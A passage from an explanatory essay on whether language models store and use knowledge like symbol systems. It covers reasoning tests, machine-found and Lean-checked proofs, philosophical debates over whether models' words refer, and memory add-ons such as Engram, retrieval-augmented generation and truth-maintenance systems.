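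Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them "were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered scores by about 17 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and by about 65 for the worst small model. A model that represented only the quantities and how they relate would ignore the size of the kiwis. But details in school problems usually matter, so a pupil might also wonder why the remark was there. The test therefore measures a habit of treating details as relevant, as well as the ability to follow form.

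### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

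*The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution was much shorter. The paper suggests that the river puzzle was rarer in the training data. If so, familiar content mattered more than the number of steps.

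Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began partly as a joke and listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had scored zero on some river puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers can't cross in a boat that holds three. He also argued that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models could produce. When he instead asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

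Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025, and neither side turned out to be entirely right. On river puzzles that had a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But in the Tower of Hanoi they still began to fail at about eight disks, even though the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit.

Small error rates that compound over many moves explain much of what remains. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting all 1,023 moves right is 36%. For 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, the chance is practically zero. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Each call gave the model the procedure and the current position and asked for only one move. The system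 repeated each call until one answer was far enough ahead in a vote.

This suggests that the model could apply the rule to any position with high but not perfect reliability, whereas a conventional program would have needed no votes. This result fits well with limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks are almost but not quite symbol systems. The surrounding program kept track of the position and controlled the model's input, so the success doesn't show that the model could have managed a million moves alone.

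### Proofs of open problems

A mathematical proof is a stricter test than a puzzle because one false step can invalidate hundreds of pages. If the problem is unsolved, the model also can't have memorised the answer.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute used at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

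One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. This is a new combination of known parts, far more advanced than "jump twice". However, the result took more than OpenAI's usual procedure.

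On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, went further and proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking program. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

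Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tests something different, because Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, says that the Lean version follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics. The achievement was spelling out every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them which tasks to do first but wrote none of the mathematics.

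### What a proof checker contributes

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is a symbol system in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and it doesn't check whether a conclusion is plausible or whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

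About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. In one case it proves only a corollary. Checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny, worthless proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The Anthropic team also ran its proof through two independent checkers.

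A checker matters most for long arguments. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that the whole argument is correct is about 1 in 22,000. If a checker rejects each bad step and lets the model try again, the model needs only about ten extra attempts.

But a checker can't propose the steps of a proof, and more than half of OpenAI's papers presented their proofs without Lean code. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of these papers over a sign error, and 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics. The network and its written reasoning can evidently produce long, correct arguments. It is unclear whether the model also used Lean while working out the proofs, because OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results.

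Written reasoning also lets a model correct its own memory. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the eighth day. Claude needed a quantity called a class number and first remembered it as 1. It then applied a formula that gave 5/12, saw that this didn't fit, recalled a related fact, and concluded that the class number was 2. Claude's weights held both the wrong value and enough other knowledge to show it was wrong, but Claude connected the two only by writing out the steps.

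The agents also needed help keeping track of what they had already done, and their early attempts failed without it. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each statement as a node linked to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could search it, see what remained to prove, and reuse one another's results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in November in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. These agents still shared an ordinary database and a store of finished code, and they started with 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

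Critics of transformers can therefore point out that the most reliable results came from networks working with symbolic tools. Marcus raised this possibility when OpenAI released its papers. These results are a good argument for hybrid systems, but it is now very hard to defend the stronger claim that networks can't follow the form of an argument. A model that merely wrote plausible mathematics could not have finished the proofs, because Lean would have rejected its invalid steps and it would not have proposed valid ones often enough.

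People who think that vectors already carry symbolic structure would expect this success, but it isn't yet direct evidence for their view. McCoy and his colleagues tested their equation on short problems in GPT-OSS-20b, and no one has published a similar analysis of the models that wrote these proofs. From the proofs alone, we can't tell whether the models used exact variables, approximate ones or some other mechanism.

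Lampinen's connectionist account best fits the division of labour, in which the networks generated the steps and outside tools recorded and checked them. The errors that models still make on syllogisms and long puzzles are also graded, as connectionists predict. But the account explains less well why the best models show almost no content effect even when they give a one-word verdict. Poddar and colleagues' prompts let some of those models reason before answering, so a test that prevented this would show how much their logic depends on written symbols.

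## Do words learned from text refer to anything?

The fifth mark of an explicit memory is a tie between a unit and the thing it means. Even if a language model recalled every fact and reasoned without errors, someone could still doubt that its word "canary" refers to canaries. This doubt is older than language models and began as an objection to symbols.

### The dictionary problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would go from one string of symbols to the next without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad adds that having all of Chinese literature would not help, and learning from such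 a collection is close to how a language model learns.

Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols according to their shape. The nodes of a knowledge graph are symbols of this kind, so a "Paris" node is no more connected to the city than the "dugong" node was to a dugong. Harnad's table of strengths and weaknesses lists the grounding problem as a weakness of symbol systems and freedom from it as a strength of neural networks. It also lists the lack of systematic structure as a weakness of networks. So the complaint that transformers have no nodes is separate from the complaint that their words have no tie to the world.

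Harnad proposed combining neural networks with symbols. A network would learn from sensory input which features pick out horses and which pick out stripes, and would attach a name to each. Symbols could then define "zebra" as "horse" combined with "stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition. These networks would receive something like images, but a transformer trained on text receives only tokens, so it lacks the link to sensory input that Harnad relied on. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that such a transformer is in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary, with vectors in place of symbols.

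Harnad considered this a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. An automated dictionary is useful even if its entries mean something only to its users, and the same could be true of a memory that stores capital cities.

### The octopus argument

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. In their story, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, although it knows nothing of what the signals for "coconut" and "tree" stand for. The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

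1. A model trained only on text has access only to form, meaning which marks occur and in what order.
2. Meaning connects those marks to something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can work out these connections from form alone.
4. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning, however well it predicts text.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked a question about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so this prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore discuss a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. That version is harder to refute because good answers no longer count as evidence of meaning.

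### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that words can have meaning without referring to things. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful but have no clear referent in the world. In their view, a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts, including what follows from it. People's writing reflects these relationships, so a model can learn them from text.

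Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, set out several objections. If every connection contributes to meaning, changing one belief about canaries could change the meaning of everything else in the network. It is also hard to explain how the roles words play in relation to one another determine the conditions under which a sentence is true. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a well-known version of the theory, thought a concept's role should also include mediating between perception and action, and a model trained only on text has neither in any straightforward sense.

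A small graph illustrates a further difficulty. Suppose it contains only (France, capital, Paris) and (Italy, capital, Rome), and we replace the names with letters:

(A, capital, B) and (C, capital, D).

This structure doesn't show whether A is France or Italy. More facts would distinguish the two, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and that something outside a network must determine which one fits our world. This matters a good deal for "Paris" but little for "perpetual motion machine", which has no real referent. Piantadosi and Hill's reply therefore works best as an account of how a model could have meaningful concepts without reference, and it leaves open whether any of the model's words refer.

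### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the premise that a model receives only form, because the words in its training text have histories that connect them to things. They ask whether a model's words refer to anything, even if the model has no way to find out what. This differs from Bender and Koller's question, which was whether a model could learn what words refer to.

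They compare two cases. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads the same claim in a one-sentence article and texts it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but "Peano" in his message still refers to Peano because a chain of earlier speakers connects the word to Peano.

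The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this kind of theory, known as externalism. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when the speaker can't recognise one. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both would have drawn the same inferences about "water" while referring to different liquids. If Putnam is right, a word's role among other words can't determine what it refers to.

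For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is then whether a language model belongs to the community whose words it uses. They leave this open, but they describe a person called Izzy who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. The comparison shows that a lack of sensory contact doesn't rule out reference. It is weaker support for the claim that models' words refer, because Izzy is human and presumably has ordinary intentions.

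The main dispute is about intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Kripke's own account, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that an implicit intention of this kind may be necessary, but they warn against demanding more of models than of children, who use names successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it makes the model continue earlier usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

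These answers do not easily cover names that a model introduces itself. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald give the example of a model that draws a picture out of typed characters and names the picture's parts. No earlier speaker used those names for those parts, so the model cannot borrow their reference from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we could credit models with the intentions needed for such names to refer if doing so gives the most tractable explanation of the models' behaviour.

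Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that if causal contact with text were enough for borrowed reference, it would be too easy to get. Even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have it. This counts against theories that require only causal contact. It is less of a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, who consider ChatGPT a member of the community because it converses in ordinary ways.

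On the least demanding theories of borrowed reference, neither nodes nor vectors have an advantage. An editor who types "Paris" into a knowledge graph is using the word as other speakers do, so the node refers to Paris too.

### Five things called grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding" itself, which Coelho Mollo and Millière found in use for five different connections:

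- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception or movement, such as a mental image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog".
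- Epistemic grounding connects it to a knowledge base, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, or rely on meanings that speakers already have, so they leave open how anything in the system came to be about dogs. The same objection applies to Harnad's own remedy, sensorimotor grounding, and to attaching a knowledge graph to a language model, which may make the model's answers more accurate but doesn't explain what the graph's nodes refer to.

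A thought experiment separates perception from reference. Suppose brain implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its word for "dog" would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements. But the network would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has, because it too would only have learned to continue records that people left behind.

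In a 2026 blog post summarizing the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, since it carries information about fire but nothing selected it for doing so. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when one fires with no edge present.

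Models learn from text by people who live in the world, so the text carries information about the world. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, whether "Paris" is the right answer to "What is the capital of France?" depends on a fact about France. Training preserves the internal states that help the model answer correctly because of the information those states carry.

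A sceptic could reply that human raters reward what they believe, so the training may select for agreement with the raters as well as for truth. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026), Florin Cojocariu accepts that only referential grounding is relevant but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

Søgaard raises a different objection, based on a model that already performs so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The versions before and after are identical, but only the later one has the history that reference supposedly requires. If people copied both, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, although no test could distinguish them. Søgaard finds this absurd, but externalists already accept something similar, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can be alike in every relevant way and still refer to different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more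 tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some restricted domains, such as board games.

### The premises in dispute

Søgaard sorts the debate into five standard positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ on whether a model has inferential meaning, which consists of relations among words, and on what could make its words refer to things. The candidates are internal structure that matches the structure of the world and external causes, such as chains of speakers or human feedback.

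| Position, with examples of its supporters | Inferential meaning | Reference through internal structure | Reference through external causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax (Bender and Koller) | No | No | No |
| Only roles (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes | No | No |
| Matching structure (Søgaard's earlier work) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chains of speakers (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human feedback (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes | No | Only for chatbots |
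| Both causes (Søgaard's current view) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table simplifies some positions. Mandelkern and Linzen don't commit to the view that models' words refer, and Søgaard suspects that people who see only syntax in language models would mostly accept inferential meaning if pressed.

Søgaard's case for matching structure starts from translation. Programs can build a bilingual dictionary by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the vectors captured only syntax or relations among words. That conclusion seems too strong, because the vectors could align if the relations among words were similar in both languages. Søgaard calls the result "weak" reference, meaning reference to another representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not count such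 a link as reference. The two sides can therefore agree on the results of an experiment and still disagree about what they show. Millière and Buckner say the same of the whole debate, because the relevance of any evidence depends on a prior theory of what gives words their meaning.

### Similar structure in colours, maps and images

Much of the evidence concerns structure. Word counts alone can produce maps and calendars, as the vectors for cities and months showed, and colours behave similarly. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' vectors for colour words correspond in structure to CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different colours look to people. The following year, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, and it could also extend a few labelled examples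 of directions on a grid to new directions, and even to rotated grids.

The examples in the prompt matter because structure alone may not determine which point stands for which month. A perfectly even circle of 12 months can be laid over another in 24 ways that preserve every distance, by turning it to any of 12 positions with or without flipping it. Only one of these puts every month on itself, and two correctly matched neighbours are enough to identify it. Real vectors are less regular, which is why programs can sometimes line up two languages without any examples.

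Researchers have also compared text models with image models. A common method takes the vector $x_i$ that a language model has for a word and the vector $y_i$ that an image model has for pictures of the same thing, and looks for a single grid of weights $M$ that converts one into the other:

$$\min_M \sum_i \lVert M x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

If $M$ also works for words not used to fit it, the two spaces have similar structure. Jiaang Li and colleagues found in 2023 that language and image models could be aligned with very little supervision, even though the models were trained on separate data for different purposes. Søgaard reports that language models become easier to align with other systems as they grow larger and better.

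This is good evidence that text contains some information about how things look. It is much weaker evidence that words learned from text refer to anything, because language models' vectors also resemble vectors computed from knowledge graphs. If similar structure were enough to ground a word, an ungrounded graph could ground it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports a correlation of 0.78 between one model's similarities and human ratings, and this result has the same limitation.

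### Evidence that could bear on reference

Experiments that change a model's internal states come closer to showing that those states represent something. Millière and Buckner recommend combining these experiments with probes and examining the model's mistakes. When an answer is wrong, researchers can check whether the internal state held the wrong value and whether correcting it corrects the answer. If both are true, that would be evidence of misrepresentation, which correlation alone can't explain.

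Probes could read the state of the board from the internal activations of the transformer trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its internal record of a square, its next move was legal on the altered board. However, later work suggests that it tracks the board with many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. The moves in the text also completely determine an Othello board, whereas text does not completely determine a real place such as Paris. Researchers still disagree about whether large language models exploit a similar match with the real world.

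Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images to a model's training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for its words to refer to anything, though it does change what information the model can receive. A model can learn which captions go with which pictures by tracking pixel patterns. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the model only translates instructions for a separate controller.

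They see more promise in models that learn perception, language and action together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training such a model favours internal states that help it bring about a particular result in the world. If the model controls a robot that packs car parts, for example, the robot's success depends on where the parts actually are, however they are described.

Success alone still wouldn't show what the model's states represent. A more direct test would alter the state that seems to represent a part's position and check whether the robot then reached for the wrong place. Even if it did, the state might not match a human concept, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, a model trained for prediction or control may categorize things differently from us. The state that guides the robot's hand could represent any surface the robot can grip, whether or not it belongs to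 a car part.

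## Does adding an explicit memory repair the failures?

If language models fail because they lack an explicit store of facts, giving them one should remove the failures. Ren and colleagues' editing tests suggest that this partly works, since a model given new facts in its prompt usually repeated them but missed more than half of their consequences.

An added explicit memory may also supply facts that the model never learned, so an improvement might show only that the model lacked information. The best tests give two systems the same information and vary how explicitly they store it.

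### Slots with learned keys

The least explicit designs add memory inside the network. An ordinary MLP layer compares the incoming vector with every one of its keys, so a larger store costs more computation. A memory layer holds far more keys and values but uses only the few whose keys match best. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced a cheap way to find them, called product keys. The layer cuts its query into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and keeps a separate list of half-keys for each. Every pairing of half-keys $a_i$ and $b_j$ has its own slot, with the score

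$$s_{ij} = q_1\cdot a_i + q_2\cdot b_j.$$

Pairing every half-key in one list of 1,000 with every half-key in another gives a million slots, but searching them takes only 2,000 half-key comparisons. The best slots must combine halves that score well in their own lists, so the layer only has to check pairings of the top few from each list.

*Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that writes a new fact only into the slots that respond most selectively to it. This should disturb other facts less than changing a whole grid of weights. But the model learns the keys and values during training, and nothing makes a slot stand for a single concept. In Wang and Sun's experiments on the reversal curse, memory layers helped only models that already predicted concept vectors.

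The survey covers dozens of other designs, which differ in where the memory enters the network and whether it forms before or during use. In KBLaM, one of the more explicit designs, a small encoder turns each sentence of a knowledge base into a key and a value, and the model's attention reads them alongside the prompt. GRACE keeps a list of corrections, each with its own key, and applies one only when a layer's activations come close to that key. At the other extreme, Doc-to-LoRA converts a whole document into adapter weights in one pass, so no fact in the document has a separate entry.

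Huang and colleagues report that designs that keep writing to the same weights accumulate the same damage as models that are edited repeatedly. They could compare resource use only roughly, because the original papers rarely use the same benchmark. They still prefer a plain text store when a system must quote exactly, trace a fact to its source, delete it, or let a person revise it.

### A table indexed by phrases

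In January 2026 researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University published a design that looks items up by their wording instead of a learned key. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that transformers waste layers on reconstructing familiar phrases. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country at "Wales" in its first layers, and did not settle on Diana until layer 6. Their module, Engram, fetches a vector for such a phrase directly:

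1. It gives the same number to tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. A hash function turns each phrase into a row number. Suppose the three tokens have the numbers 7, 2 and 9. A toy function might multiply them by 3, 5 and 11 to get 21, 10 and 99, then combine these with XOR, an operation on their binary digits, to get 124. In a table with 101 rows, the remainder after division by 101 gives row 23.
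4. Engram does this with eight hash functions for each phrase length and joins the 16 rows it finds into one vector, $e$.

A table can't have a row for every possible phrase, so unrelated phrases often share one. Using several hash functions helps, because two phrases that share a row under one function will rarely share rows under all eight. Engram also checks whether the result fits the context. Leaving out a small smoothing step, it adds the result to the running vector $h$ as follows:

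$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e.$$

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. If the fetched vector doesn't match the context, α is close to 0 and the table contributes almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Most of the model's parameters are therefore idle at any moment. In small models, moving 20–25% of the idle parameters from experts to Engram's table gave the best results. The researchers then trained two 26.7-billion-parameter models on the same text, one of which had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table.

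| Test | Without table (%) | With table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The two tests of plain facts improved least, though they should have improved most if the lack of a lookup mechanism were the main obstacle to recall. This fits the evidence that the number of facts a model can hold depends mainly on its size, which was the same for both models. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters raised the PopQA score to 21.2% and the TriviaQA score to 51.8%.

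The gains in reasoning seem to come from freeing the early layers for other work. By one measure of similarity, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without the table. Engram also helped with facts that only the prompt contained. After further training on long texts, Cheng and colleagues tested the models on following chains of variables through a prompt of about 32,000 tokens. An Engram model scored 87.2%. A model without the table, which had predicted text equally well before the training on long texts, scored 77.0%.

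The trained model stored much of its knowledge in the table. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. They caution that the rest of the network was trained with the table in place, so removing it may cause other damage.

Even so, Engram is an index of phrases more than a memory for facts. "Princess Diana" and "Princess of Wales" lead to different rows, whereas a knowledge graph would connect both names to one node. Changing a row to correct a fact about Diana would also affect any other phrase that uses that row.

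### Finding passages and following links

A store outside the network can hold facts in a form that people can read. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), divides documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When a question arrives, the system finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's and adds them to the prompt. This works well if one passage contains the answer, but it can fail if the model has to combine two. To name the capital of the country where Angkor Wat stands, the model may need one passage that places Angkor Wat in Cambodia and another that gives Phnom Penh as Cambodia's capital. The second may not mention Angkor Wat, so the system may miss it.

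In *IndexRAG* (2026), plain vector retrieval reached 54.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, 44.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 20.4% on MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require several facts. According to *MemGraphRAG* (2026), retrieving more passages helps at first but the gains soon level off, because the search depends on surface similarity and misses the links between passages.

A knowledge graph can supply those links. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) explains that HippoRAG builds a graph from the text and ranks its nodes with personalised PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walker visits it. If the question names Angkor Wat, the walker starts at that node. At each step, it either jumps back to the start or moves to a random neighbour, with equal probability. If the graph is just the chain Angkor Wat – Cambodia – Phnom Penh, the walker spends 58% of the time at Angkor Wat, 33%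 at Cambodia and 8% at Phnom Penh. The system can find Phnom Penh in a single search, while nodes with no path to Angkor Wat score zero.

But the walker also follows links that aren't labelled "capital". In a realistic graph, it would visit Cambodia's rivers and kings too, and the language model would have to pick out the right passage. The search is closer to the graded network of Collins and Loftus than to a rule that follows one link and then another.

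On MuSiQue, *MemGraphRAG* reports 14.65% for GPT-4o-mini without retrieval and 38.30% for HippoRAG 2, though the two figures may use different scoring. Most of that gap could come from having access to the documents. Comparing graphs with plain retrieval is fairer, and those results are mixed. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* says earlier studies found that graphs help more with questions that require joining facts than with simple lookups. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) cites two studies in which graphs did not perform best on every type of question. In *Mem0* (2025), the developers of the commercial memory system Mem0 report that adding a graph raised its overall score by only about 2%.

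Another approach is to train the model to search. *RouteRAG* (2025) describes systems such as Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, which use reinforcement learning to teach a model to retrieve passages several times before it answers. Such a model can search for Angkor Wat, read that it is in Cambodia, and then search for Cambodia's capital. Each search works like a written step in a chain of thought, because it puts the bridge entity's name into the text. Older systems such as REALM and RETRO train the network together with an external store. Cheng and colleagues point out that people can update such a store without expensive retraining.

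### When a stored fact goes out of date

Even if a memory store can be edited, entries that have become false may go unnoticed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 cases in which new information invalidates old information without explicitly contradicting it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both remarks within up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and asked three kinds of question. They asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, asked for a bike maintenance plan as if the user did, or asked for a suitable commute without mentioning either remark.

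All the added memories in this table were tested with GPT-4o-mini. The percentages are averages over cases where the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one and cases where it affects the old one indirectly.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Question that needs the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no added memory | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
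| With Zep, a knowledge graph that records dates | 6.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| With LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| With CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no added memory | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |

Four of the five existing memory systems, including Zep, did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. The comparison slightly favours the plain model, because Chao and colleagues always kept the two relevant sessions when they shortened the conversation to fit its prompt. Still, Zep's graph of dated facts was clearly not enough to repair the failures.

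LightMem's records show that the problem began when it stored the new remark. The old entry was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Both versions then remained in the store with equal standing. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but 99% of its answers to those questions were still wrong.

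CUPMem, the researchers' own system, checks old entries whenever new information arrives. For the attribute that changed and any others the change might affect, a language model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current value is unknown. With CUPMem, a small model was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at rejecting false assumptions, but Gemini was better at using the new fact unprompted. This suggests that a well-kept store can't fully replace a capable model.

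### Withdrawing one of three observations

A broken leg changes one fact directly and others indirectly. Computer scientists have studied how to trace such effects since Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system in 1979. The system stores each conclusion with the reasons for it and withdraws the conclusion when none of those reasons remain.

The security researcher Jordy Zomer built a modern version after finding that language models lost track of what they had established during long investigations. Zomer (2026), in *I accidentally turned LLM memory into program analysis*, gives an example with three observations:

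- An attacker controls object A in a computer's memory.
- Object A points to object B.
- Object B belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Zomer's program, Lemmalog, uses Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules. The rule it needs here could be written like this:

`controls_kernel(X) :- controls(X, Y), points_to(Y, Z), kernel(Z).`

The sign `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". The program derives from the three observations that the attacker controls a kernel object, and it records which observations it used. Two hours later, a debugger shows that A doesn't point to B. When someone removes that observation, the program also removes the conclusion and anything derived from it.

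If the system had saved everything as notes, the store would contain the original observation, the conclusion and the correction. In a search for whether the attacker can reach the kernel, the closest match would be the old conclusion. The correction mentions only A and B, so a similarity search might not return it. Even if it did, the model would still have to infer that the conclusion depended on the mistaken observation.

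A conclusion can also have more than one source of support. If the attacker controls another object, C, which also points to B, the conclusion should still hold if A is lost. Lemmalog therefore tracks every way it derived a fact. Counting the reasons for a conclusion would not always be enough, because two conclusions could support each other after their original evidence was gone.

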